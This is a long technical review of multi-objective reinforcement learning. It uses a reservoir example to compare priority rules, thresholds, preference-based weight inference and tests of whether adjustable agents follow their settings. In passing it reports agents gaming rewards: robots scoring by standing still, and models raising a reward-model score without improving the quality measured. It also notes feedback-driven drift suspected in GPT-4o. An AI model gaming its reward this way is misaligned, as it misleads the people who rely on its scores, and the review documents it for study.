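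In *LPPG-RL*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) object that earlier methods for continuous control need thresholds that suit the scale of the rewards, and that choosing them takes prior knowledge and repeated tuning. Their method uses each objective's gradient, which is the direction in which changing the network's parameters would improve that objective fastest. Suppose a network has two parameters, the gradient for power is (1, 0) and the gradient for irrigation is (−1, 1). Following the irrigation gradient would reduce power. If power has priority, the algorithm removes the conflicting part and moves in the direction (0, 1), which improves irrigation and, for a small enough step, leaves power unchanged.

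Sometimes no update direction avoids harming a higher priority, which could stall training. The algorithm then drops the lowest priority and tries again. Some of its updates also consider only the highest priorities. The researchers report better performance and stability than two earlier methods in a simulated two-dimensional navigation task, which is very different from managing a reservoir. Their proof does not rule out the method ending at a local optimum, so a better policy may exist.

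### Priorities written as a formula

Fulfillment Priority Logic, the alternative to hand-tuned weights that El Mabsout and colleagues propose, lets engineers combine objectives with operators such as "and" and "or". Each objective first needs a fulfilment score between 0 (complete failure) and 1 (complete success). "And" is the generalised mean that Kim and colleagues use for groups of people, applied to these scores with $p \leq 0$. At $p = 0$ it is the geometric mean. To give an objective $f$ lower priority, the engineer adds an offset $\delta$, which makes it look partly fulfilled already:

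$$[f]_\delta = \frac{f + \delta}{1 + \delta}, \qquad \delta \geq 0$$

Suppose the reservoir team divides the scores by 10 and writes "irrigation and power, with an offset of 0.5 on power". The offset raises C's power score from 0.4 to 0.6 and B's from 0.8 to 0.87. If $p$ is so low that only the lowest score counts, C wins with 0.6 against B's 0.5. With the geometric mean, B wins with 0.66 against C's 0.6. The engineer therefore still has to choose numbers that can decide the balance. El Mabsout and colleagues say that reasonable changes to these numbers mostly affected how fast their agents learned, but in the reservoir example, changing the numbers can change the policy.

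The formula can guarantee a minimum for each objective. With two objectives and $p = -2$, a combined score of 0.9 means neither is below about 0.83. Because the formula applies to expected returns, this guarantee is again about averages.

The experiments compared an algorithm trained with these formulas against others trained on the tasks' usual single rewards. On a simulated one-legged robot, the algorithm needed 27,400 steps to reach a standard score of 2,000, against 66,600 for a leading alternative. When the researchers removed the formula but kept the rest of the algorithm, the average score after 48,000 steps fell from 2,289 to 750. Many agents trained without the formula learned to collect about 1,000 points by standing still. Standing still scored close to zero under the formula, because the formula required every part of the robot to move forward.

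These results are good evidence that priorities can speed up learning and block one kind of cheating. They are weaker evidence for letting practitioners set the balance, because El Mabsout and colleagues wrote the formulas themselves and judged the agents by each task's original reward. The researchers also acknowledge that their algorithm reaches lower performance in the long run.

### A threshold against a flexible trade-off

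An agent trained with a threshold can get stuck early on, when it hasn't yet learned how to meet the threshold and receives no credit for anything else. A smoother rule might help. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) points out that almost any rule for combining objectives has a smooth version. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2022), in *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making*, tested a smooth rule against a threshold. Theirs transforms the value $x$ of each objective and adds up the results:

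$$f(x) = \begin{cases} \ln(x + 1) & \text{if } x > 0 \\ 1 - e^{-x} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Large losses therefore count far more than large gains. A gain of 4.6 on one objective makes up for a loss of 1 on another, but making up for a loss of 3 takes a gain of nearly 200 million. In principle, a big enough gain can compensate for any loss, but when losses are large, the rule works almost like a limit on them.

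In their BreakableBottles task, an agent carries bottles along a short corridor until it has delivered two. It can carry both at once, but then it has a 10 per cent chance of dropping one at each step between the two ends, and a dropped bottle breaks. One objective rewards fast delivery and the other penalises bottles on the ground. The researchers also kept a score hidden from the agent, which deducted 50 points for each bottle left on the ground. They also ran three similar tasks. The table gives the average hidden scores during 5,000 training episodes and in 100 episodes afterwards.

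| Task | Threshold, during | Flexible, during | Threshold, after | Flexible, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BreakableBottles | 1.81 | 6.54 | 36.00 | 36.00 |
| UnbreakableBottles | 27.09 | 27.99 | 43.63 | 43.64 |
| Doors | 3.87 | 4.38 | 43.00 | 43.00 |
| Sokoban | 10.76 | −10.29 | 40.00 | 4.36 |

In BreakableBottles, the agent with the threshold sometimes stopped making progress on deliveries. While it was still trying random actions, every action that could finish the task carried too great a risk of breaking a bottle. The flexible rule always gave deliveries some credit, and its agent learned sooner. Learning sooner matters if an agent has to train on real equipment, where mistakes do damage. For an agent trained in a simulator, the scores after training matter more, and the threshold's scores were as good or better in every task, apart from a difference of 0.01.

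Sokoban shows the danger of flexibility. The agent has to push a box out of its way, and the quickest push leaves the box permanently stuck in a corner. The flexible rule did badly even after training, but it also reached 40.00 when the researchers divided the rewards for speed and success by 100. Its earlier failure came from the units, which also influence the effect of ordinary weights. The threshold depended on units too. When the researchers divided the penalty for dropped bottles by 10 in BreakableBottles, the threshold's score after training fell from 36.00 to 27.58, and the flexible rule's fell to 16.02. Both methods still require someone to decide how much harm one unit represents.

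### Limits that nobody can meet

A limit can also be impossible to meet, perhaps because conditions have changed since someone set it. Suppose a turbine fails and every policy's power score halves, so A scores (5, 0) and B scores (4, 5). If engineers retrain the agent with a limit of 6 on power, the multiplier keeps rising because no policy reaches the limit. Once the multiplier passes 5, A becomes the best policy. The farms then lose all their water for one extra point of power, and power is still below the limit.

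There is little direct evidence on how often this happens. *Infeasible optimization problems and the hierarchical augmented Lagrangian method in imitation learning* (2026) studies the problem in systems that learn by copying demonstrations. It cites a method in which the user chooses a reward threshold. The method's developers warn that the limits may go unmet for a long time and make learning unstable. The paper also suggests that software that learns the limits itself may be more likely to end up with impossible ones.

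Limits that are each reasonable can also conflict. With both turbines working, no policy delivers at least 8 points of power and 6 of irrigation. Qiu, Wang and colleagues point out that methods that treat all limits alike fail in such cases, whereas an order of priority determines which limit to relax. If the power limit comes first, the result is B, which misses the irrigation limit by 1 point. If irrigation comes first and lotteries aren't allowed, the result is C, which misses the power limit by 4. The operator should see both results before choosing the order.

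Small violations caused by errors in training are easier to deal with. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) analyses training with a slightly stricter limit than the real one, which makes such errors less likely to cause a violation. An operator who needs an average of 4 points of power could have the agent aim for 4.2, and would lose about 0.13 points of irrigation. This works only if some policy can meet the stricter limit.

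The software could also stop and ask a person. Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert observe in *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important* that an agent with many objectives and very cautious settings might never act, and suggest that this can be a good time to ask. At the reservoir, the software could report that the two limits conflict, show the operator B and C, and ask which limit to relax.

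## The view that the balance should be inferred from people's judgements

An operator who has to choose which of two conflicting limits to relax is in effect judging which of two outcomes is better. Some researchers would use software to ask people for such comparisons from the start and infer the balance from their answers. Few people could say how many points of irrigation one point of power is worth, but an operator who has watched two simulated years may know which was better managed. *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* argues that comparisons are easier because people don't have to reduce everything they care about to one reward. Zeng (2025), in *Learning a Policy from User Preferences*, adds that picking from a few options usually takes less mental effort than describing what one wants, and that people learn what is possible as they go. These claims are plausible,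 but only experiments with real users can show how well people judge the trade-offs they see.

### Inferring a weight from answers

People sometimes answer carelessly or change their minds, so the usual method doesn't treat an answer as proof. It uses the logistic choice model, also known as the Bradley–Terry model, in which the better option is only more likely to be chosen:

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta (u_i - u_j)}}$$

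Here $u_i$ and $u_j$ are the utilities of the two options, and $\beta$ measures how reliably the person answers. With $\beta = 1$, a person picks the better option 73 per cent of the time when its utility is 1 point higher, and 95 per cent of the time when it is 3 points higher.

Suppose the reservoir operator's utility is a weighted sum with an unknown weight $w$ on power, and the operator says that B is better than A and better than D. B leads A by $5 - 7w$ and leads D by $13w - 5$. With $\beta = 1$, the probability of getting both answers is

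$$L(w) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(5 - 7w)}} \times \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(13w - 5)}}$$

| Weight on power | Probability of both answers |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 0.7 | 0.52 |
| 0.9 | 0.21 |

The probability peaks at a weight of about 0.54. The two answers, taken literally, would rule out every weight below 5/13 or above 5/7. The logistic model only makes those weights less likely, so one careless answer doesn't permanently exclude the true weight.

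If all weights seemed equally likely beforehand, the average weight after these answers is about 0.58. Utility is linear in the weight, so the policy with the highest expected utility is the best one at the average weight, which is B. The software could select B from a list, enter 0.58 into a preference-conditioned policy, or train a new policy for that weight.

### Choosing the next question

A good question is one whose answer the software can't already predict, but even the least predictable question may not settle which policy is best. Suppose every weight is equally likely and the operator answers reliably. A and D tie at a weight of 0.5, so the answer to "A or D?" halves the range of possible weights. B could still be the best policy whichever way the operator answers, so the software always needs a second question.

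It is better to start with "B or D?" If the operator says D, which happens with probability 5/13, the weight is below 5/13 and D is the best policy, so the software can stop. Otherwise it asks "A or B?" and then stops. This takes 1.6 questions on average instead of 2, even though the first question divides the range less evenly.

When there are many policies and people's answers are unreliable, researchers use approximate rules. Zeng describes earlier work by Roijers and colleagues that used Thompson sampling to learn weights from pairwise questions. This method draws a random guess from the current probability distribution and acts as if the guess were true. The guesses vary more when the distribution is wide, so the software explores more when it has little information. That work dealt with one-step choices, which are much simpler than running a reservoir.

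### Answers that no weights can explain

Software that assumes a weighted sum doesn't need to ask about C, because no weights make it the best option. Suppose the operator sees C anyway and prefers it to both D and B. If $w$ is the weight on power, C's utility is $6 - 2w$ and D's is $10 - 10w$, so preferring C to D implies that $w$ is above 0.5. B's utility is $5 + 3w$, so preferring C to B implies that $w$ is below 0.2, and no weight satisfies both conditions.

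The operator isn't confused, because anyone bound by the supply contract for 4 points of power would give these answers. But the logistic model allows for mistakes, so the software can still estimate a weight. With $\beta = 1$, the most likely weight is about 0.50, although the probability of both answers at that weight is only 9 per cent. The software would then select B, which the operator has just rejected in favour of C. Asking the same questions again would make the estimate more precise but no more accurate. If the software also estimated $\beta$, the best fit would be zero, which corresponds to an operator who answers at random.

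A different utility function can solve this. Kubo and colleagues' shortfall rule, for example, fits both answers at every weight for which it selects C, and the software still has only one number to estimate.

However, the shortfall rule cannot represent some other people's preferences. Someone whose utility is a weighted sum, with 0.45 on power, prefers both B and D to C. Under the shortfall rule, preferring B to C requires a weight above 5/11 and preferring D to C requires one below 2/7, so no single weight fits both preferences. Engineers therefore need to check which kind of utility function fits the answers before they trust the weights. A more flexible function could fit both operators, but estimating it would require more answers.

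One can also avoid assuming a utility function by asking people to compare policies on each objective separately, once for power and once for irrigation. *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* proves that these comparisons are enough to identify the whole Pareto front, including policies like C. They don't show which of those policies the operator wants, so someone still has to choose.

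### Learning from comparisons during training

Despite its name, *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* doesn't present a way to infer a person's balance. Its method, Pb-MORL, gives a teacher two short clips of behaviour and a set of weights, and asks which clip is better if the objectives matter in those proportions. The answers train a neural network to predict the reward for each objective. If $\hat{\mathbf{G}}(\sigma)$ is the list of predicted returns for clip $\sigma$, the model is

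$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_0 \mid \mathbf{w}) = \frac{\exp(\mathbf{w}^\top \hat{\mathbf{G}}(\sigma_1))}{\exp(\mathbf{w}^\top \hat{\mathbf{G}}(\sigma_0)) + \exp(\mathbf{w}^\top \hat{\mathbf{G}}(\sigma_1))}$$

This is the same logistic formula, except that the weights are known and the rewards are unknown. Yang and colleagues' envelope Q-learning uses the predicted rewards to train a preference-conditioned policy. As more answers arrive, the algorithm updates the reward network and recalculates the rewards for its stored experience. Engineers no longer have to write the rewards, but users still have to enter weights.

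Each round of questions covers 300 pairs of clips under 10 sets of weights, or 3,000 judgements, which is more than any person could keep up. The teacher in the experiments was a script that calculated the true weighted reward of each clip and always gave the right answer. The proofs also assume that answers are consistent, so that someone who prefers the first clip to the second and the second to the third also prefers the first to the third. The researchers leave inconsistent answers and better ways to choose questions to future work.

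The researchers compared Pb-MORL with envelope Q-learning trained on the true rewards. On three standard tasks, average utility was about the same, though Pb-MORL covered less of the front in one where rewards were rare. Pb-MORL had higher average utility on a simulated energy store and a simulated motorway, and it also covered more of the front on the motorway. The researchers attribute these gains to the flexibility of preferences. But the script's answers came entirely from the true rewards, so the gains can't reflect better knowledge of what people want. They more likely arose because the learned rewards were easier to train on.

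Zeng's master's thesis at Delft University of Technology takes a more direct approach, in which the user's choices narrow the search while the agent trains. The algorithm first trains a varied group of policies, each on its own weights. In every later round, the user sees the best policies so far and picks a favourite. If the favourite scores $z$ on an objective, only policies that score at least

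$$\ell(z) = z - \delta \sqrt{|z|}$$

on that objective can receive further training. The margin $\delta$ leaves some room for exploration. If the reservoir operator picked B and $\delta$ were 0.5, the limits would be 6.6 for power and 3.9 for irrigation, and A, C and D would all drop out of training. The operator can still change direction by picking an older policy from outside the limits.

Here too, the users were simulated. In one test, the user had a target outcome and always picked the policy closest to it. The tasks were to drive a car up a hill quickly without using much fuel, and to make a robot run fast without exerting much effort. Zeng ran each method five times per target and counted a run as failed if it exceeded a fixed number of training steps.

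| Task | Target | Successful runs, interactive | Successful runs, non-interactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | Balanced | 5 | 5 |
| Car | Mainly speed | 5 | 0 |
| Car | Mainly low fuel use | 5 | 3 |
| Robot | Balanced | 3 | 5 |
| Robot | Mainly speed | 1 | 4 |
| Robot | Mainly low effort | 5 | 1 |

Narrowing the search helped with three of the four lopsided targets because the algorithm didn't spend time on policies the user would never choose. It did worse on both balanced targets (for the car, it was only slower) and on the fast robot. According to Zeng, the search got stuck because the simulated user kept picking the same policy and the limits blocked detours that might have led to a better one. In a separate test, one run ended up with no policies that met its limits.

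Early choices are also risky because a car that learns to save fuel before it can climb the hill takes longer to get there, and may use more fuel in the end. The simulated user had a fixed preference, but a half-trained policy is poor evidence of what a finished one will do. A real operator might notice the lack of progress and choose differently, or might tire of being asked. Zeng didn't test either possibility.

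Users could also answer the questions after training. Zeng tested this by training a full set of policies, then using an existing method to guide the simulated user to one of them over three rounds, with three options in each. Neither approach was consistently better, though asking afterwards usually gave better results for the robot when the user wanted a balance. For a reservoir, these results are a good reason to ask afterwards, because an operator would rather spend an hour choosing than be on call throughout training.

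### Options with no common measure

All these methods assume there is a preference to find. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, argues that sometimes there isn't one. Two options are incommensurable if neither is better and they aren't equally good. The classic example is Sartre's student, who had to choose between joining the Free French and staying with his mother.

Philosophers test for incommensurability by slightly improving one of the options. Suppose the operator has no preference between B and D, and the engineers then find a version of B that produces slightly more power. If B and D were equally good, the improved B would be better than D. If the operator still has no preference, B and D are incommensurable.

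A single weighted sum can't represent an operator's inability to rank two options, because it always scores one option higher or both the same. A Pareto front can't identify this inability either. B and C are both on the reservoir's front, but one operator may clearly prefer B while another can't rank them.

An operator who has to answer will still pick something, and Wang points out that the pick can express an existing preference, an arbitrary choice, or a preference formed by thinking the matter over. The recorded answer is the same in each case, which makes the balance hard to infer. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* accepts "incomparable" as an answer, but Wang doubts that this would work on a large scale, because most people can't reliably tell incommensurable options from equal ones, or from options they know too little about.

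Wang tentatively proposes using several reasonable sets of weights and letting the agent act only when the same option is best under all of them. If the weight on power is 0.3 in one set and 0.45 in another, D is best under the first and B under the second, so the agent would treat the choice as hard. The choice would stay hard if B's power score rose from 8 to 8.5, as the small-improvement test requires. A clinician's tool that lists every drug that is best under some reasonable weighting follows much the same rule. Someone still has to decide which weights are reasonable, and C won't be best under any set of weights. Wang presents the idea as a conceptual exploration and doesn't test it.

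An agent that recognises a hard choice can refer it to a person, pick at random, or resolve it by revising its own objectives. Wang doesn't think people should always step in. A self-driving car that handed every hard choice to its driver would be dangerous, whereas a decision about next season's water can wait for a meeting. Picking at random is quick but makes it harder to hold anyone accountable. Wang knows of no technology that lets an agent revise its objectives as people do, and isn't sure one would be desirable, partly because some trade-offs may be for people to make even if machines could make them.

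A minority of philosophers think that in a seemingly hard choice, one option is always better or the two are equal, and people just can't tell. If they are right, further questions and better information could bring the operator's answers closer to the truth. Wang rejects this view but doesn't argue against it in the paper. If Wang is right, the operator may have no preference between B and D until they think about it, and the software's question may be what prompts them to do so. Even then, Wang's argument is only a weak objection to methods that just show people the options, since those leave people to recognise a hard choice themselves.

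### Learning from what people reward

People also express judgements by approving or disapproving of what an agent does. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) uses a mathematical model to compare trade-offs learned from such feedback with weights that a designer fixes in advance. In each situation, the agent either completes its task or follows a rule of conduct that conflicts with it. For example, an assistant might have to decide whether to share a document.

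The fixed policy weighs the value of the task against the seriousness of breaking the rule, and the higher the weighted value of the task, the more often it completes the task. If the task has any weight at all, a valuable enough task will almost always win, even where people never approve. The learned policy just counts. If a situation has come up $n$ times and people rewarded the task in $k$ of them, the policy completes the task with probability

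$$f = \frac{\alpha + k}{\alpha + \beta + n}$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ (no relation to the $\beta$ in the choice model) describe its tendency before any experience. With both set to 1, a policy that has seen people reward the task in 8 cases out of 10 completes it 75 per cent of the time.

Brennan and colleagues tested both policies in 144 simulated situations. In 60 of these, the task was never rewarded. They measured how much more slowly copies of each agent multiplied than copies of an ideal one. Even with the best possible weights, the fixed policy lost about 7 per cent per generation. The learned policy overtook it after about nine encounters with each situation. After 20,000 generations, or about 139 encounters with each situation, the learned policy lost about 0.5 per cent per generation.

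The comparison favours learning in one obvious way, because the learned policy could adjust its behaviour separately in each of 144 situations, while the fixed policy used the same two weights in all of them. No people took part, since a formula determined which action was rewarded. Brennan and colleagues acknowledge that their result doesn't show that learning is better in general.

Their definition of a good trade-off also depends on unusual assumptions. All copies of the agent face the same situation and the same verdict, those that took the rewarded action multiply, and the rest disappear. The chances of each verdict never change, and the number of copies is so large that luck averages out. If people reward the task with probability $p$ and a share $f$ of the copies completes it, the long-run growth rate is, apart from a constant,

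$$p \ln f + (1 - p) \ln (1 - f)$$

which is highest at $f = p$. The ideal agent therefore completes the task exactly as often as people reward it. If that is 80 per cent of the time, each copy earns approval in only 0.8² + 0.2² = 68 per cent of cases, whereas always completing the task would earn it in 80 per cent. Having some copies do the less popular thing protects the population from being wiped out by a single verdict.

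This makes little sense for the reservoir. If operators approve of favouring power on four hot evenings out of five, they don't want the agent to favour the farms at random on the fifth. They probably have a reason, such as dry soil, that the agent should learn to recognise. Brennan and colleagues show that when each copy is judged separately, as when customers judge their own assistants, it is best to always take the action that people reward more often.

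Their findings about later training rely less on that ideal. Suppose an agent has met a situation 100 times and people never rewarded it for completing the task. It then moves to an automated test that rewards only finished tasks. If both starting values are 1, the agent needs 100 encounters in the test before it breaks the rule at least half the time. But someone who checks one decision per encounter will more likely than not have seen a violation after 12. An agent that gives more weight to recent experience changes faster. A balance learned from feedback can therefore drift when the source of the feedback changes, and OpenAI suspected that something similar happened when it added users' ratings to GPT-4o's training. Brennan and colleagues recommend that designers prohibit an action outright when they are sure people would never approve of it, instead of leaving the agent to learn the rule.

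## Whether the agent delivers the balance that was asked for

However people choose a setting, it helps them only if the agent follows it. Suppose a technician wires the reservoir's slider backwards, so that a request for power runs policy D and a request for irrigation runs policy A, with B still in between. The night-shift controller would soon notice, but a reader of a research paper about the agent might not, because the most common scores would be the same as if the slider worked.

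### Scores that leave out the setting

To evaluate an adjustable agent, researchers usually run it under many settings and score the whole collection of outcomes. With two objectives, the hypervolume is the total area of the rectangles that stretch from a chosen reference point to each outcome, counting overlaps once. Sparsity averages the squared gaps between neighbouring outcomes, and a low figure counts as good because it means a finer choice. Expected utility draws weights at random and credits the agent with the best outcome in the collection $\mathcal{F}$ for each draw:

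$$\text{EU} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{w}}\Big[\max_{\mathbf{V} \in \mathcal{F}} \mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{V}\Big]$$

De las Heras Molins and colleagues point out that this assumes the agent always runs its best policy for the weights it receives. None of the three scores depends on which setting led to which outcome. The backwards slider produces A, B and D, just as a correct one does. If every weight is equally likely, both have an expected utility of 7.75, but the controller with the backwards slider would actually average 3.34.

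An agent that ignores the slider can also score well. If it runs B whatever the controller enters, its expected utility is 6.5, or 84 per cent of the maximum for these policies. Its hypervolume, measured from (0, 0), is 8 × 5 = 40. An agent with all three policies would get the same hypervolume, since A and D each score zero on one objective and add no area. Measured from (−1, −1), the hypervolume would be 54 for the agent that always runs B and 61 for the agent with all three, so whether the adjustable agent scores higher depends on the reference point.

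*On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Bonin, Strickland and Durand, 2026) defines expected utility differently, using the return the agent actually achieves under each set of weights. By this definition, the backwards slider gets its true score of 3.34, but the agent that is stuck on B still gets a fairly high 6.5.

Another option is cosine similarity, which compares the directions of the list of weights and the list of returns. *PD-MORL* (2022) uses it in training to steer the agent's predicted returns towards the requested weights. Some researchers have used it to evaluate finished agents. It measures only the size of the mismatch, so it can't distinguish an agent that delivers too much power from one that delivers too little.

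### Three games

De las Heras Molins and colleagues propose using Spearman's rank correlation to measure controllability separately for each objective. It compares the ranking of the settings by their weight on an objective with their ranking by the return on that objective. A result of 1 means the two rankings are identical, −1 means they are reversed, and 0 means they are uncorrelated.

The researchers tested this on Tetris, a version of Snake with many snakes on one grid, and MOBA, a battle game between two teams of five. In each game they trained a preference-conditioned agent and two agents that couldn't respond to the weights on the objectives. One was an ordinary PPO agent with a single reward, and the other trained under changing weights but never received them as an input. For each algorithm and game, the researchers trained 30 agents from different random seeds and kept the best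 runs. They evaluated the preference-conditioned agent under 30 evenly spaced sets of weights.

| Game | Objective | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Tetris | Clearing several lines at once | 0.87 |
| Tetris | Dropping pieces quickly | 0.73 |
| Tetris | Rotating pieces | 0.70 |
| Snake | Eating food | −0.16 |
| Snake | Eating dead snakes | −0.66 |
| Snake | Avoiding collisions | 0.96 |
| MOBA | Avoiding death | 0.52 |
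| MOBA | Gaining experience | 0.74 |
| MOBA | Destroying towers | 0.06 |

The usual scores barely reflected this. In MOBA, the PPO agent beat the adjustable agent on hypervolume (1.33 to 0.37) and expected utility (2.31 to 1.69). In Snake, PPO led on hypervolume and tied on cosine similarity. Sparsity did separate the adjustable agent from the others in all three games, but the adjustable agent scored worst because its outcomes were more spread out.

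The Tetris agent also responded to a change in the middle of a game, as a night-shift controller would need to. For the first 500 steps, the weights favoured quick drops and clearing multiple lines equally. The researchers then put all the weight on rotation, and after a short delay the agent rotated its pieces much more often.

Although the study used 30 seeds, its correlations describe only the selected runs, and another training run might respond differently. The researchers selected runs for how well they played and for their return at equal weights, not for how well they followed the weights. The figures for food and towers also missed the study's threshold for statistical significance.

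Differences in the size of the rewards may explain part of the variation. In MOBA, a tower earns a reward of 4.53 and a point of experience about 0.0017, so towers could dominate the agent's choices unless their weight is tiny. In Snake, food earns 0.1 and a piece of dead snake 0.01, so a piece of dead snake would count for more than food only if the user gave it more than ten times the weight.

### What a low correlation can mean

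Even a perfect agent can have a low correlation, so a low correlation doesn't by itself show that the agent ignores its setting. The following argument uses only the definition of an optimal policy for a weighted sum and isn't taken from any source.

Start with the case in which the weight on power rises and the other weights shrink but keep their ratio to each other. Let $P$ be the return on power and $O$ the average return on the other objectives, weighted in that fixed ratio. If the weight on power is $\alpha$, the utility is $\alpha P + (1-\alpha)O$. Suppose the best policy at $\alpha$ achieves $(P, O)$ and the best policy at a higher weight $\alpha'$ achieves $(P', O')$. Each is at least as good as the other at its own weight:

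$$\alpha P + (1-\alpha) O \;\geq\; \alpha P' + (1-\alpha) O'$$

$$\alpha' P' + (1-\alpha') O' \;\geq\; \alpha' P + (1-\alpha') O$$

Adding the two lines and simplifying gives

$$P' - P \;\geq\; O' - O$$

If power had fallen, the other objectives would therefore have fallen by at least as much. The second policy would then be worse on power and on the other objectives, so it couldn't be the best at $\alpha'$. Raising one weight in this way therefore never lowers that objective's return if the agent is optimal.

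The guarantee no longer holds if the ratio between the other weights changes, which can happen only with three or more objectives. Suppose the reservoir team adds boating as a third objective and has two policies, E and F. E scores 5 for power, 5 for irrigation and 0 for boating, while F scores 3, 0 and 10.

| Weights on power, irrigation, boating | Utility of E | Utility of F | Power delivered |
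|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3, 0.6, 0.1 | 4.5 | 1.9 | 5 |
| 0.4, 0.1, 0.5 | 2.5 | 6.2 | 3 |

The weight on power rose but power fell, even though the agent did exactly what the weights required, because boating gained so much weight at the expense of irrigation. All three games have three objectives, and the 30 sets of weights vary the ratios between weights as well as the individual weights, so a low correlation between an objective's weight and its result doesn't prove that the agent failed to follow the weights.

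This defence might account for the correlations of 0.06 for towers and −0.16 for food, but hardly for the −0.66 for dead snakes. If the test weights cover every ratio equally at each level of power, the distortions average out, and an optimal agent's correlation can be near zero but shouldn't be clearly negative. The proof also assumes that the same returns are available under every setting. That may not hold in Snake, where up to 256 snakes share the grid and the number that die affects how much there is to eat. De las Heras Molins and colleagues suspect a problem in the design of the reward for dead snakes.

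Rank correlation can mislead with two objectives as well. If the reservoir's weight on power rises from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, an optimal agent runs D four times, B four times and A three times. Its correlation is 0.94 rather than 1, because power stays the same across several weights. An agent that raised power slightly at each step, from 4.0 to only 4.1 over the whole range, would get a 1, even though a controller would find its slider useless.

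### Changing one weight at a time

A fairer test raises one weight while the others keep their ratio, and records how much the returns change as well as their order. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *One Policy, Many Styles*, come close to this with a simulated humanoid robot. The robot has to walk at a given speed in a given direction, and users can adjust five aspects of its style: energy use, arm swing, foot clearance, step width and smoothness. The researchers raised each weight from 0.05 to 0.95 in turn and kept the ratio of the other four fixed. (The reward for walking correctly has its own constant weight, so its ratio to the four does change, and the guarantee above isn't exact here.)

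For every pair of settings in a sweep, they then checked whether the one with the higher weight also had the higher return. In one software framework, 79 to 85 per cent of pairs were in the right order, depending on the training method, and in a second framework 92 to 94 per cent were. Guessing would get about half right. Ties count as errors, and energy use hardly changed once its weight passed 0.4, so some of the errors probably come from ranges where a higher weight could bring no further improvement.

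Huang and colleagues also measured leakage, which is how much the other objectives move when a user changes one weight. In the second framework, the other objectives moved on average 70 to 79 per cent as much as the one the user adjusted. A user who asked for a wider arm swing would also notice other changes in the walk. Even a perfect agent would show some leakage, because raising one weight lowers the other four.

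In the first framework, training with the rewards combined into one number at the very start gave about twice as strong a response as combining them later, but around 2.5 times as much leakage. In the second framework, the difference in leakage was smaller and the response hardly differed. Hypervolume was highest with early combination in the first framework but lowest with it in the second. Engineers therefore can't yet rely on a general rule and have to test their own agent.

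*GraphAllocBench* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that hypervolume and obedience can move in opposite directions. In its simulated city, an agent divides limited resources such as water and labour among competing demands. The researchers also compute their ordering score by raising one weight at a time from 0 to 1 and taking a rank correlation, which they rescale so that 1 is perfect and 0.5 means no relation. They set the other weights at random, but don't make clear whether the ratio between those weights stays the same throughout a sweep.

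The experiments on the three largest problems, with 100 resources, 100 demands and five objectives, compared a simple neural network with a graph network, which is designed for data about connections. The table gives averages over five training runs for the version of the graph network with the highest hypervolume.

| Problem | Hypervolume, simple (millions) | Hypervolume, graph (millions) | Ordering score, simple | Ordering score, graph |
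|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6a | 3.6 | 14.2 | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| 6b | 4.2 | 14.6 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| 6c | 7.9 | 33.7 | 0.82 | 0.54 |

On problem 6c, the graph network had four times the hypervolume but barely responded to changes in the weights. A researcher who reported only hypervolume would recommend the graph network. That might be right for a decision maker who will look through the outcomes and pick one, but not for a user who sets the weights with a slider.

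Language models have done better on such tests, though the tests were easier. He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model for All*, put numerical weights in the prompt and trained a model to produce rewards that match them. They compared it with other adjustable models on two pairs of qualities, humour with helpfulness and harmlessness with helpfulness. They scored each model by Kendall's tau, the share of pairs of settings in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Their method scored 1.00 on both pairs of qualities. Rewarded Soups, which averages the parameters of separate models, scored 1.00 and 0.96, and Rewards-in-Context, which puts target scores in the prompt, scored 0.78 and 0.91. With 11 settings there are 55 pairs, so a score of 0.78 means about six were in the wrong order.

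The ratio problem can't arise with two qualities, so these figures are easier to interpret than those from the games. But He and colleagues were testing their own method, and they used reward models instead of human judges. A model can learn to score higher on a reward model for humour without becoming funnier, so someone who turned up the humour might not agree that the setting worked.

### How training can narrow the response

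Reinforcement learning is slow, so algorithms commonly reuse old experience by relabelling it, which can make agents stop delivering some of the trade-offs users ask for. If the agent tried to follow one set of weights and achieved a different trade-off, the algorithm stores the experience as though the user had asked for the trade-off the agent achieved. Bonin and colleagues describe a hopping robot that has to balance speed against energy use and falls over after a few steps. Its brief shuffle forward provides little information about any sensible balance, but the algorithm records it as what the user wanted. After many such falls, the agent has learned mostly about a small part of the range of trade-offs.

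Relabelling did harm in 19 of the 36 combinations of algorithm and task tested, helped in one and made no clear difference in the rest. A set of weights counted as abandoned if the best utility available there was more than 10 per cent below what the same algorithm achieved without relabelling. Relabelling left 69 per cent of the range abandoned. Storing a blend of three parts requested weights to one part achieved trade-off reduced this to 6 per cent, and 16 of the 19 harmed cases recovered. An agent trained with relabelling may work well at the few settings someone happens to try, so a practitioner could miss the abandoned ones.

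### What adjustability costs

Supporters of a fixed balance worry that an adjustable agent performs worse at each setting than one trained only for that setting. Results from the three games partly support this. De las Heras Molins and colleagues found that ordinary PPO tended to reach better outcomes, while the adjustable agent offered a wider spread. PPO's advantage was especially large in MOBA.

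The cause is less clear. In MOBA, the agent that trained under changing weights without seeing them had a hypervolume of 0.34, about as low as the adjustable agent's 0.37. Seeing the weights therefore wasn't the problem, and the loss more likely came from training under many different weights. Each agent had the same number of training steps, but the adjustable one had to spread them over the whole range of weights. Tuning may also matter, because the researchers searched for good training settings for the adjustable agent only in Tetris, where it had the best hypervolume of the three agents. They used the software's defaults in Snake and MOBA. They also describe performance during training as comparable to PPO's, so the loss may be smaller than it appears from the hypervolume figures.

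Another possible reason is that the objectives conflict during training. Ambadkar and colleagues found that in 36 to 53 per cent of training steps on simulated robots, the network changes that would improve different objectives pointed in opposing directions. An agent with a fixed weighted sum faces the same conflicts but can settle on one compromise, whereas an adjustable agent has to learn a different one for each setting.

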